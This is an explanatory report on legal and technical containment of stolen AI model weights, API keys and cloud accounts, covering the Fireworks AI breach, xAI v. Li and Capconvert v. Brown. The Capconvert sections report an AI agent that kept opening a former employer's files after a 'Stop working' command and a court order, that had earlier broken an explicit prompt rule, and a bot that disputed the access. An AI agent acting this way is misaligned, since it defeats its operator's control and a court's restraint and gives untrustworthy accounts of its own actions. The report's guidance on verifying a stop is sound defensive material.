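# Emergency containment of stolen model weights and cloud accounts pending investigation

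## What can be frozen when model weights or accounts are stolen

Emergency containment means taking reversible steps to stop the use of something stolen or misused before the full facts are known. In artificial intelligence, this may be a model, an account used to access one, or the computing power that runs it. Responders usually know little in the first hours, and may be unsure who the intruder is, how much the intruder took, or whether the person they suspect did anything at all. Their measures have to stop further harm while allowing for the possibility that the first account of events was wrong.

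A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, says developers store the weights in what amounts to a single computer file. It argues that having the file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a slightly more cautious view from researchers at the policy institute RAND. They say the weights condense the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements that went into the model, and in some cases, but not all, would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The thief still needs software that can load the file and, for a large model, many expensive processors.

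Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is how *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) defines an "open-weight model". A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Customers send it requests through an account or an API key, a secret string that lets software use the service, with the use billed to the account. With a cloud account, the customer rents storage and processors from a cloud company, and the model weights may be kept in that storage.

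### Stolen access and stolen files

Someone who steals an API key depends on the provider for every answer. Key revocation, which disables the credential, therefore ends the thief's access and stops the victim's bill from growing. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports figures from Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant on "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

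Once weights have been exfiltrated, meaning copied out of the developer's systems without authorisation, whoever holds the copy can run it on any suitable machines without sending requests that the developer could refuse. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the copy. Many safeguards are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026), and whoever holds the weights can alter those safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stolen closed weights as carrying the risks of open-weight models, potentially without the mitigations.

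One kind of theft can lead to the other, because accounts contain files. The breach of Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers, illustrates this. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that on 6 October 2026 the company found an outsider using its internal credentials. The outsider had reached the settings of certain evaluation jobs, where customers had stored their API keys and tokens. A day later, someone used compromised credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Cursor, which makes coding software, traced its own incident to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to records from Cursor's coding agents, and credentials left in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October. By then Fireworks had been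 containing the incident for more than three weeks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all the customers' incidents.

Defenders can cut off access only through the credentials they know about, and revoking those credentials does not recover anything the intruder has already downloaded.

### The person, the account, the infrastructure and the file

A court can order a person not to use, copy or pass on what they have, or to hand over their devices. Anyone who disobeys risks being held in contempt and sanctioned. In the United States the quickest such order is the temporary restraining order (TRO), which preserves the situation until a judge can hear both sides. A judge may grant it ex parte, without first hearing the other side, if the applicant shows, among other things, that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. A preliminary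 injunction, issued after a hearing, can then last until the case ends or the court changes the order. These orders depend on the court being able to identify and reach the person, so the threat of contempt is little deterrent to an anonymous group abroad.

Freezing an account is simpler than containing stolen weights. The provider suspends the account or revokes its keys, normally under its own terms of service and without a court order. But the account's owner is often the victim, and revoking a stolen key also cuts off the company it was stolen from and any of that company's products that rely on it.

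The infrastructure that serves a model includes servers, storage, network routes and internet domains. An operator can disconnect a machine while leaving its disks intact. Freezing infrastructure can also stop the use of copied files, since a large model needs hardware to run. If the thief rents processors, the rental company can stop the work if it learns what its customer is running, but the same machines may also serve people uninvolved in the theft. If the thief owns the hardware, there is no rental company to shut it off.

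The last thing that can be frozen is the weight file itself. Investigators can seize the drive that holds it, or a custodian can lock a copy away. If the developer encrypted the weights beforehand, withholding the decryption key can make a copy useless, but nobody can add that protection to an unencrypted copy that has already left the developer's systems. Any measure against a file reaches only the copies that somebody has found, so one overlooked backup is enough to defeat it.

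Most real responses combine several of these. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges, closed unauthorised network paths and isolated the affected systems. These steps secured accounts and infrastructure but did not affect the intruder personally or any copies the intruder had made.

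### Six questions about any restraint

A court order and a provider's decision to revoke a key look very different, but the same six questions can be used to describe both: who can act, how fast, what the restraint covers, what evidence survives, how the people affected can challenge it, and when it ends. Most of these questions can be answered for the Fireworks breach.

Fireworks acted on its own authority. It told the police and hired Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, but the published accounts mention no court order. Its customers also acted, each on its own side of the connection. When containment involves a chain of companies, its speed depends on how quickly they notify one another. Fireworks began containment on the day it discovered the misuse and began notifying customers the next day. Uber heard on 9 October and severed its data connections.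 Notion, which makes workplace software, heard only on 2 November and then disconnected its systems.

The restraint should list precisely what it freezes, because anything not listed keeps running. On 24 October the attacker got in again by another route. A cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines had its own incident on 23 October, and the attacker used it to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload.

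Investigators have two standard tools for preserving evidence. A preservation request asks a provider to keep existing data while investigators seek the legal authority to obtain it. A forensic image is a complete and verifiable copy of a disk, which examiners can study without altering the original. Fireworks' bulletins are a reason to use these tools early. In the first, the company said it had so far found no evidence of access to customer models, datasets or training data. After a month of examination, including the investigation with Unit 42, it confirmed on 9 November that the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports.

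The public record of the breach includes little about how the measures could be challenged or when they would expire, which is fairly typical when a company acts alone. Someone under a court order can ask the judge to change or lift it, and a temporary restraining order expires unless the court extends it. A customer whose working key has been disabled can complain to the provider or rely on whatever the contract allows, and the measure may have no end date. Notion told its users that it had disabled one feature while it investigated and no longer ran open-weight models through Fireworks. The part of the notice that Greig quotes gives no end date. A compromised key should never be reactivated, so the provider restores the customer's access by issuing a new one.

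### Restraint and deletion

Permanent deletion is a different measure from freezing. The clearest American example involved a company's own models, those of Everalbum, a Californian firm that ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and that it had kept the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts indefinitely after promising to delete them. In January 2021 the FTC announced a proposed settlement requiring Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' uploads. The Commission approved the final order on 6 May 2021, according to DisputeSoft's *FTC Orders Everalbum to Destroy Illegally Obtained Facial Recognition Algorithms*. The order covered models built even partly from photos that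 the company had used without permission.

The complaint was about how Everalbum had obtained and used the data, not about theft of the models, and deletion served to deprive the company of the gain. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the decision a course correction because it did not let Everalbum keep the "fruits" of its alleged conduct. A legal notice on JD Supra contrasts it with the earlier settlement with Google and YouTube, which had required no such forfeiture. Everalbum accepted the terms without admitting or denying the allegations.

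Unlike an emergency measure, the deletion order came at the end of the case, after the agency had made its allegations and the company had settled them. Everalbum had already closed the app in August 2020, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology*, so the order did not affect users of a running service.

Deletion in the first days of a theft case would do much more harm, because it would destroy proof of what the thief took. To show that a file on a suspect's laptop is the stolen model, an examiner compares it with the original and also needs traces of when the file arrived, where it came from, and whether anyone copied it onwards. If the owner of a breached server wipes it to remove the intruder, that may also erase the logs that could contain those traces. If Fireworks had erased its affected systems on 6 October and kept no images,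 it might never have learned that its first bulletin was incomplete.

The same traces can also clear a suspect. An accused engineer may say that the file on their drive is a public open-weight model, that they trained it themselves, or that they never opened the folder. Only the drive holds the evidence to support these claims, so a suspect who deletes everything when told to destroys their own defence and may look guilty for doing so.

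A seized disk or suspended account often holds other people's property, such as a customer's data, a colleague's code, or a model that a business adapted for its own use. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, or right about only one folder, someone has to return whatever wasn't stolen.

Each copy of the weights kept as evidence could itself be stolen or run, and for a sufficiently dangerous model that risk may outweigh the convenience to investigators. Having a custodian hold a sealed image addresses most of this risk. The custodian can still destroy the image once the case is over, whereas evidence destroyed earlier cannot be recovered.

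### What is known of actual thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a theft might not become public. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. RAND researchers cited in *Certified Safe* judged current security practices insufficient and doubted that even large investments would keep out the best-resourced states.

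Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in letters dated 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that one such theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper writes in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights have become known, and that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

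The closest to a confirmed case since then is Fireworks, a platform for open models. The company has acknowledged that the intruder reached business customers' model weights, which it says were incomplete. This does not establish that anyone now has a working copy, and the weights were not those of a leading laboratory's secret flagship model.

Other related incidents in 2026 involved source code, internal datasets and credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes how hackers took about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral, offered them for no more than $25,000, and threatened to publish everything if no buyer came forward. The hackers described the files as about five gigabytes of internal source code, including code for training and delivering models. Mistral said that the intruders had not compromised its core repositories or hosted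 services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at the model-sharing platform in July, with no sign of tampering in its public models.

A much larger dispute concerns extraction, often called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November with the select committee on China, concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The original weights stay on the provider's servers during extraction. Closing the accounts used to send the questions stops further extraction, but the other developer still has the new model it trained on the answers.

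In a leak, the person who spreads the file received it with permission. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy then began to circulate publicly. The developer has a list of recipients, but the file may be on thousands of machines before anyone checks the list. An employee who takes files they were allowed to open at work falls between a leaker and an outside thief. The company usually knows the suspect's name and often which devices and accounts they used, so a court can address an order to a specific person.

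## xAI v. Li: a restraining order over devices and cloud accounts

Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and helped train its Grok models. On 28 August 2025 xAI sued him in federal court in the Northern District of California, alleging that he had copied its trade secrets before leaving for its competitor OpenAI. Five days later Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his phones, computers and online accounts. Most of the difficulties with the order arise because she could issue it without first deciding whether he had stolen anything.

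### What xAI alleges

According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, and on 1 August he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving its systems. It emailed Li that day to demand that he return and delete the files.

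xAI says Li met its lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with his own criminal defence lawyer present. It says he admitted taking the files, and also admitted deleting logs and renaming and compressing files to hide what he had done. He also gave xAI a handwritten statement. The company calls these facts "beyond dispute", but this is one side's description of a meeting, and a confession to copying files would not settle whether they were trade secrets.

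For a few days the two sides tried to avoid going to court. Li let xAI hold two laptops and a phone, unopened, as a sign of good faith. On 18 August he signed an authorisation that let an expert hired by xAI or its law firm make forensic images of his devices and accounts, and xAI held off suing. xAI says the arrangement failed because Li left out the password to the most important account, a password he had changed on 11 August after receiving the demand letter. His lawyer replied that Li could not remember it. xAI also says it found accounts Li had not listed.

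The complaint lists model weights among xAI's secrets, but it describes what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies". Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li is accused of stealing the "entire code base", so the case seems to be about source code. Li's contract defines confidential information broadly enough to cover weights as well, and a judge could use much the same order for them.

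### What the judge ordered

Both sides attended the hearing on 2 September. Li's lawyer conceded early on that Judge Lin would issue a restraining order but raised concerns about its contents. Judge Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that day. It is xAI's draft with her modifications.

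Li had three business days to give up control of every personal device and online storage account he could access, such as Gmail, Google Drive and iCloud. The surrender would last up to 14 days to allow a forensic examination. He also had to return any papers and list in writing every personal device, account or place where he had kept or opened xAI's information. He had to supply his passwords and authentication codes and leave them unchanged for those 14 days. If he had forgotten a password, he had to help xAI recover it.

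In the meantime Li could not log in to his existing devices and accounts, use or share xAI's information, or destroy material. The ban on destruction covered xAI's files as well as his emails, messages and devices going back to 26 February 2024, the day he joined the company, including "forensic remnants" on those devices. That ban also applied to anyone acting in concert with him. The ban on logging in had no 14-day limit, so as written, Li could have received his laptop back after two weeks and still been barred from logging in to it until the order expired.

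Judge Lin also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, suppliers, consultants or customers. Read literally, the second ban covers discussions with anyone who pays for ChatGPT. Both bans would last until xAI confirmed that Li no longer had any of its information. This gave xAI much control over when he could return to his field, although the bans would still expire with the rest of the order.

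These clauses are delicate because the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the federal law behind xAI's main claim, does not allow an injunction that prevents someone from entering an employment relationship. A judge may set conditions on the job if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, but not merely because of what the person knows. California law is especially protective of employees. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the xAI cases, explains that courts there reject the theory that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use an old employer's secrets. Li could in principle have taken a job at OpenAI that did not involve generative AI, but that was hardly a realistic option for someone with his training.

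Judge Lin let xAI begin discovery at once. Discovery, in which each side demands evidence from the other, normally starts later in a case. Li had seven days to answer written questions under oath and produce documents, and ten days to sit for a deposition (in-person questioning under oath).

The order would expire at 9 p.m. on 7 October unless the judge extended it for good cause or the parties agreed to extend it. At a hearing that morning, Li was to argue why the judge should not replace it with a preliminary injunction.

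### What evidence would survive

The order barred Li from deleting anything, yet the purpose of the 14-day surrender was an examination to "identify, remediate, and/or delete" xAI's information. The two clauses are compatible on paper, since the ban on deletion applied to Li and people acting with him, not to an examiner working for xAI. But Judge Lin did not specify who would do the examination, whether they had to image a device before removing anything from it, or who would keep the image.

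Losing Li's copy of the code would do xAI little harm, because it has the original. The traces of how the file was handled are harder to replace and could help either side. If Li did rename files and delete logs, xAI's case may rest largely on those traces. Deleting a file changes some of them and frees its disk space, so later use of the disk may overwrite what remains.

xAI's contracts don't solve this. Under his employment agreement, Li had to give the company a "computer-usable copy" of any confidential data on his own systems and then permanently delete it. That puts the copy first, but a copy of a file preserves its contents and may lose the traces around it. The August authorisation provided for a full forensic image and also let xAI delete what it found, and the passages that xAI quotes do not fix the order of the two steps.

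Cloud accounts are harder because a customer has no disk to hand over. An examiner with the password can export the files and whatever version history the service shows. The provider holds the detailed records of who logged in and from where, and may discard them on its own schedule. The order did not tell any provider to preserve data. xAI would need to subpoena the provider, while criminal investigators have their own tools, as the Linwei Ding case illustrates.

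Investigators had already secured many of Li's devices. According to his court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car, person and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took three phones, several computers and a flash drive. xAI had also begun analyzing devices that Li handed over in August. The judge's order did not guarantee either the seizure or the analysis, and seizing a phone does not necessarily preserve everything in the linked online account.

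Imaging first would remove most of the conflict. The examiner images each device, exports each account, and computes a hash of the result, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The examiner then seals one copy before removing xAI's files from the devices that go back to Li.

A neutral forensic firm that answers to the court seems best placed to hold the sealed copy, even if it is slower and costs more. Judge Lin came close to this in her clause on legal privilege, where she gave third-party imaging with redactions as an example of how Li could comply. xAI's expert could start fastest and would know what to look for, but the copy would also contain Li's private messages and his letters to his lawyers. The August authorisation shows how broad such a search can become, since it defined relevant data to include anything "generally within" Li's field of work. Li's own lawyers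 are a poor choice too, because the order barred his agents from possessing xAI's information. The FBI keeps evidence for a possible prosecution and does not work for either party in the civil case.

### The test for a temporary order

Judge Lin gave her reasons orally and wrote only that the evidence met the legal requirements. A colleague on the same court, Judge Beth Labson Freeman, explained the test at length in a smaller case that November. Juries.AI, which makes software for simulating courtrooms, had dismissed its co-founder Vincent Sheu on 31 October 2025. Its chief executive declared that Sheu still had access to the source code and was restricting the company's access to its bank account, which held more than $400,000, and to an Amazon cloud account with over $190,000 in credits. Juries.AI sued on 24 November and asked for an ex parte order. The US District Court for the Northern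 District of California issued its *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* the next day.

The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, and judges apply it to restraining orders and preliminary injunctions alike. The applicant must show all of the following:

1. It is likely to win the case. Under the DTSA, this means proving that it owned a trade secret, that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, and that this caused damage. Juries.AI described its source code and juror data, and the encrypted, password-protected storage in which it kept them.
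2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. Judges in this district have presumed such harm when someone misappropriates proprietary information. Judge Freeman also pointed to the locked accounts and to Sheu's stated wish to see the company closed.
3. The balance of hardships favours it. She saw no legitimate interest that Sheu could have in the company's secrets.
4. The order serves the public interest. Protecting trade secrets does, in her view, provided the order is narrow enough to allow lawful competition.

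The first requirement is flexible in the federal courts of the western states, where an applicant who shows only "serious questions" about the merits can still succeed if the hardships tip sharply its way and it meets the other two requirements. If the order would make someone do something rather than stop, the law and facts must clearly favour the applicant. Juries.AI had to meet this higher standard because it wanted its property back. The judge found that it had, on facts that would justify the order "if true". Those facts came from the other founder's declaration, and Sheu had not yet given his version in court.

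Sheu had to return the company's property unaltered within 48 hours of receiving the order. He also had to transfer or disable the two-factor authentication so that the chief executive could log in. The order gave Juries.AI no authority to delete anything from his devices, so it put evidence at less risk than the order against Li. But one clause barred him from "accessing" any document in his possession relating to the case, which would seem to include papers he needed for his reply, due a week later.

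Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an applicant for a restraining order without notice must clearly show, by specific facts in a sworn statement, that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify what efforts they made to give notice and why the court should not require it. Juries.AI's lawyer emailed the papers to Sheu's last known address. An order issued without notice can last at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the restrained person consents. Judge Freeman set a hearing for 4 December and made her order expire on 9 December, 14 days after she issued it. The order against Li ran for 35 days because both sides had agreed to the date and Judge Lin considered the issues complex.

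Rule 65 also requires the applicant to post security, which is money to cover the losses of anyone the court wrongly restrains. Judges in this circuit have discretion over the amount and may require nothing. Judge Freeman waived the security, reasoning that an order not to use stolen information could not realistically harm Sheu. That reasoning assumes the information was stolen, which was in dispute.

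Li had more to lose, since his order restricted his work. OpenAI withdrew his job offer, although the restraining order may not have been the cause. One of Beck Reed Riden's posts places the withdrawal after the order. According to another, which summarises OpenAI's court filing, the company revoked the offer shortly after Li accepted it, which he had done by 1 August. Judge Lin's order does not mention security, and Li's employment contract already allowed xAI to seek an injunction without a bond. A person who was wrongly restrained can generally recover damages only from the security, so without one Li would probably have no such claim against xAI.

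A person restrained without notice can ask the judge to dissolve or modify the order on two days' notice to the other side, or less if the judge allows. The judge must then rule as promptly as justice requires. Sheu could have used this procedure, but Li, whose lawyer had been at the hearing, would have had to rely on the judge's general power to change her own orders. An appeal is usually available only once a preliminary injunction replaces the temporary order.

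### Seizure without warning

Orders like these depend on the defendant obeying them. If a judge expects the defendant to disobey, the DTSA, which Congress passed in 2016, allows the judge to have officers seize property to stop a trade secret from spreading. The judge can order this ex parte, but "only in extraordinary circumstances" (18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(2)). Neither Judge Lin nor Judge Freeman used this power.

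The applicant must give specific facts showing that the defendant would evade an ordinary Rule 65 order, and would destroy, move or hide the material if warned. It must also show that it faces immediate and irreparable injury, that it is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it by improper means, and that the defendant has actual possession of the secret and of the property to be seized. Refusing the seizure must harm the applicant more than granting it would harm the defendant's legitimate interests, and substantially more than granting it would harm any third parties. The application must describe what officers should seize and, where reasonable, its location, and the applicant must not have publicised the request.

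A seizure comes with stronger safeguards than any in Li's order. Law enforcement officers carry it out, and the applicant cannot take part. The court takes custody of the material, and neither side may open or copy it until both have had a chance to be heard. Storage devices stay off the internet until the hearing unless both sides consent. The judge can appoint an independent special master to separate the stolen information from unrelated material and help return the unrelated material. Anyone with an interest in the seized material can ask the court to encrypt it.

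The hearing must take place within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. The applicant has to prove its case again at the hearing, and anyone the seizure harms can move to dissolve or modify the seizure order at any time. The applicant must provide security, and people who suffer from a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the applicant for damages, including lost profits and loss of goodwill. The security does not cap what third parties can recover.

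xAI could have argued that Li fitted these conditions. It alleged that he had deleted logs, changed a password and failed to disclose accounts. But it had written to him on the day it found the copying, so by the time it sued, a surprise seizure was no longer possible, and the FBI already had many of his devices. The accounts were the remaining gap, and the seizure power suits them badly. It requires actual possession, and the data in an iCloud or Google account are on the provider's machines.

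### How Li could resist

Li's strongest objection was based on the criminal investigation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, and they can invoke it in a civil lawsuit. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving car technology, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) noted that this protection also covers answers that could lead to other evidence for a prosecution.

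The privilege against self-incrimination can also protect the act of producing an existing document, even though nobody forced its author to write it. By handing it over, the person may be admitting that it exists, that they have it and that it is genuine. Admitting that it exists reveals less if investigators already know about it, so the scope of a request matters. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao*, Chhabria (2020) let a man named Zhang raise the privilege against Tesla's subpoena because of the subpoena's "striking breadth". Tesla had not limited its requests to information the government already possessed, so Zhang might have had to identify new incriminating material.

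Li's position was similar. The FBI already knew about the phones it had taken, so Li would add little by acknowledging them, but a list of every device and account that had ever held xAI's information would be much more useful to a prosecutor. Li's lawyers argued that xAI designed its questions to supply a "link in the chain" for law enforcement.

Judge Lin anticipated the objection in her order. She gave Li one day to identify the parts he refused to obey on this ground, and gave each side until 8 September to file up to ten pages of argument. She thought the privilege might apply to the surrender of devices and passwords and to the discovery demands. It did not appear to affect the bans on using the information, destroying evidence or working on generative AI, so those could stay in force while the parties argued.

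According to Beck Reed Riden, the judge ruled on 9 September that Li had to attend his deposition and respond to discovery, but could assert the privilege question by question. She also let xAI seek evidence from third parties "without further delay", so it could gather facts without relying on Li's answers. Because this was a civil case, xAI could ask the court to infer from Li's silence that his answers would have hurt him, which a jury in a criminal trial may not do.

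The other protections in the order were more modest. If a device held confidential communications with his lawyers, Li had to provide a privilege log, listing what he was withholding and why, and produce the rest by other means. The order covered only devices and accounts that he had created or used since joining xAI, so it would not cover a disk he had last used as a student. He could also buy a new phone and open new accounts, provided he moved nothing from the old ones. This kept him from being cut off from ordinary life, but he still had no access to his contacts, family photographs and old correspondence.

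### After September 2025

The hearing on a preliminary injunction moved from 7 October to 2 December 2025. Judge Lin allowed the parties to postpone it by agreement only if they also confirmed good cause for extending the restraining order, so the order probably stayed in force past its original expiry date. In its later posts, Beck Reed Riden covers xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI but does not report how the December hearing ended.

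That suit, filed on 24 September 2025, accused OpenAI of poaching xAI's engineers to obtain its secrets. The restraining order against Li turned out to hurt xAI in that case. In an amended complaint, xAI alleged that Li had opened his accounts from OpenAI's network. OpenAI answered that he never joined, and by the time of the February 2026 ruling, Beck Reed Riden treated that as settled. If Li never worked at OpenAI, xAI had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took.

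Judge Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She dismissed it again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she concluded xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and she did not let xAI amend its complaint again.

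Neither ruling decided whether Li took anything. In February, Judge Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees" (quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*), which means only that such claims could go forward. Her September 2025 finding that the evidence justified a restraining order was also provisional. She made it five days into the case, before Li had answered any questions under oath.

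## Capconvert v. Brown: a restraining order over AI agents and models

The order against Xuechen Li was based on the assumption that nothing more would happen to xAI's files once he stopped touching his devices. That assumption may be wrong for someone who runs AI agents, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as autonomous programs with access to the user's computer, files and online services. An agent can keep opening files after its user leaves the keyboard. In 2026 the same federal court in California faced this problem in a dispute between Capconvert, a search marketing agency, and its former employee Benjamin Brown.

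Capconvert alleged that Brown secretly began building a competitor, Signyl, while he still worked at the agency, and that he used its confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models. Capconvert obtained a temporary restraining order shortly after suing. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says the order barred Brown and Signyl from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" Capconvert's information. The same ban covered any bot or AI agent developed, trained or prompted using or with reference to that information. The order also required a forensic examination of Brown's electronic devices. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 May 2026.

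### What the court decided in July

Brown admitted that his agents kept using Capconvert's information after the restraining order. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs), and that the later activity came from a "background process remaining alive". He argued that this activity was left over from the shutdown and that he had not used anything himself.

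On 28 July a magistrate judge, who handles parts of a case for the district judge in charge, found that Brown and Signyl had violated the order. The judge wrote that the distinction between Brown's acts and his agent's "rings hollow", because the order banned both the information and any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data, and Brown had used such an agent. Brown also said he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that Brown was making a technical argument about his compliance while admitting that he lacked technical expertise, and that nothing in the record suggested he had asked an expert whether his method would work.

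This appears to stop short of a finding of contempt. Capconvert had asked for an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why the court should not hold it in contempt. The magistrate judge also granted such an order over the defendants' resistance to the examination of one of Brown's devices. When a district judge presides over a case, a magistrate judge normally certifies the facts, and the district judge then holds a hearing and decides on contempt (28 U.S.C. 636(e)). Faegre Drinker reports no fine or other sanction, and no later ruling on the matter seems to be public.

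Defendants can still avoid contempt at that stage. Another judge in the Northern District of California, in a case between Lauri Valjakka and Netflix, described civil contempt as disobeying a "specific and definite" order by failing to take "all reasonable steps" to comply. The accuser must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. In *Logistics Guys Inc. v. Cuevas*, a judge refused a transport company's request to hold a former employee and others in contempt. It is hard to call two typed commands "all reasonable steps," so Brown may do better to argue that parts of the order were too indefinite.

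A week after the Capconvert decision, the federal appeals court for the western states also considered who is responsible for an agent's acts. The case concerned Perplexity's agent, which shops on Amazon for customers who are logged in to their accounts. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March under state and federal hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The appeals court vacated it on 4 August. It held that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. In both this case and Capconvert, the court looked to the person running the agent. But the cases involve different laws, and Perplexity's customers had asked for the shopping, whereas Brown says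 he told his agent to stop. Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, still considers the courts' guidance on liability uncertain. He advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits.

### Why the instruction failed

An AI agent combines an ordinary program with a language model. The program sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns a next step, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out that step and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something interrupts the program. An instruction to stop working enters this cycle as more text, which the model may misinterpret or follow only in part. A second copy of the agent, running in the background with its own conversation, may never receive the instruction.

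Cron, the scheduler on many servers, starts each command on a list at its set time. Disabling an entry prevents future starts but does not end a job that is already running, so Brown's account of a surviving background process is at least technically plausible. Some servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts any process that exits.

There had been an earlier sign that instructions might not keep AI agents out of Capconvert's files. Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets* (2026) describes a document in the court record, apparently a prompt to an AI agent. The document's stated purpose was to make clear to any agent working with Brown that it must not open those files. It sets out "the most important rule you have" and says that the agent broke this rule on 26 February and nearly destroyed Brown's career. If the document is accurate, an agent had already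 opened the files once, and the response was a more strongly worded instruction.

Another bot allegedly "disputed" that the access had happened. Neither text is good evidence. When asked about its past conduct, a language model generates a plausible answer from whatever text is in its context. An access log is much more reliable because the storage system writes it automatically when the access happens.

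### What a verified stop requires

To stop an agent reliably, someone has to work from outside it, on the computers and accounts it depends on. They first list everything that is running or could start again, including processes on each computer and rented server, scheduled jobs, supervisors and other copies of the agent. Agents hosted by an outside company need a separate check because they won't appear among the processes on the user's laptop.

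The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. An agent typically holds one key for its language model and others for storage, email or code. Without the model key, the program can't call the model that chooses its actions, although scripts the agent has already written can still run. Revoking the storage keys cuts off the agent's access to data held online. Changing a password may not be enough, since some services issue tokens that keep working afterwards.

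The agent can open files on its own computer without an online credential, so someone has to block access to them separately, for example by disconnecting the drive or moving the files to an encrypted archive held by a lawyer or examiner. Personal AI accounts are easy to overlook. *Preventing Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that some employment agreements now cover these accounts and "memory export", which means moving an AI tool's saved memory to another service. An agent that loses access to a folder may still have a summary of it in its memory.

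These steps have to preserve the evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may contain the best record of what was running. Before shutting it down, an examiner should save the logs, schedules, prompts, conversation histories and saved memories, along with every version of the model files. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* predicts that parties in future trade secret cases will demand prompt histories and outputs, and suggests including AI records in litigation holds, which are instructions to keep material that a lawsuit may need. An agent left running while the examiner copies these records may keep violating the order. The examiner can mostly avoid this problem by first cutting the agent's access to the data and pausing its processes, while leaving the computer on.

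Someone competent then has to check the result and sign a statement of their findings. They can test whether the old credentials still work and check the storage logs over the following days for new attempts to open the files. The statement should list the machines and accounts they examined and any they could not reach. Faegre Drinker recommends hiring a technical consultant for this, which is sensible but may be expensive for an individual defendant.

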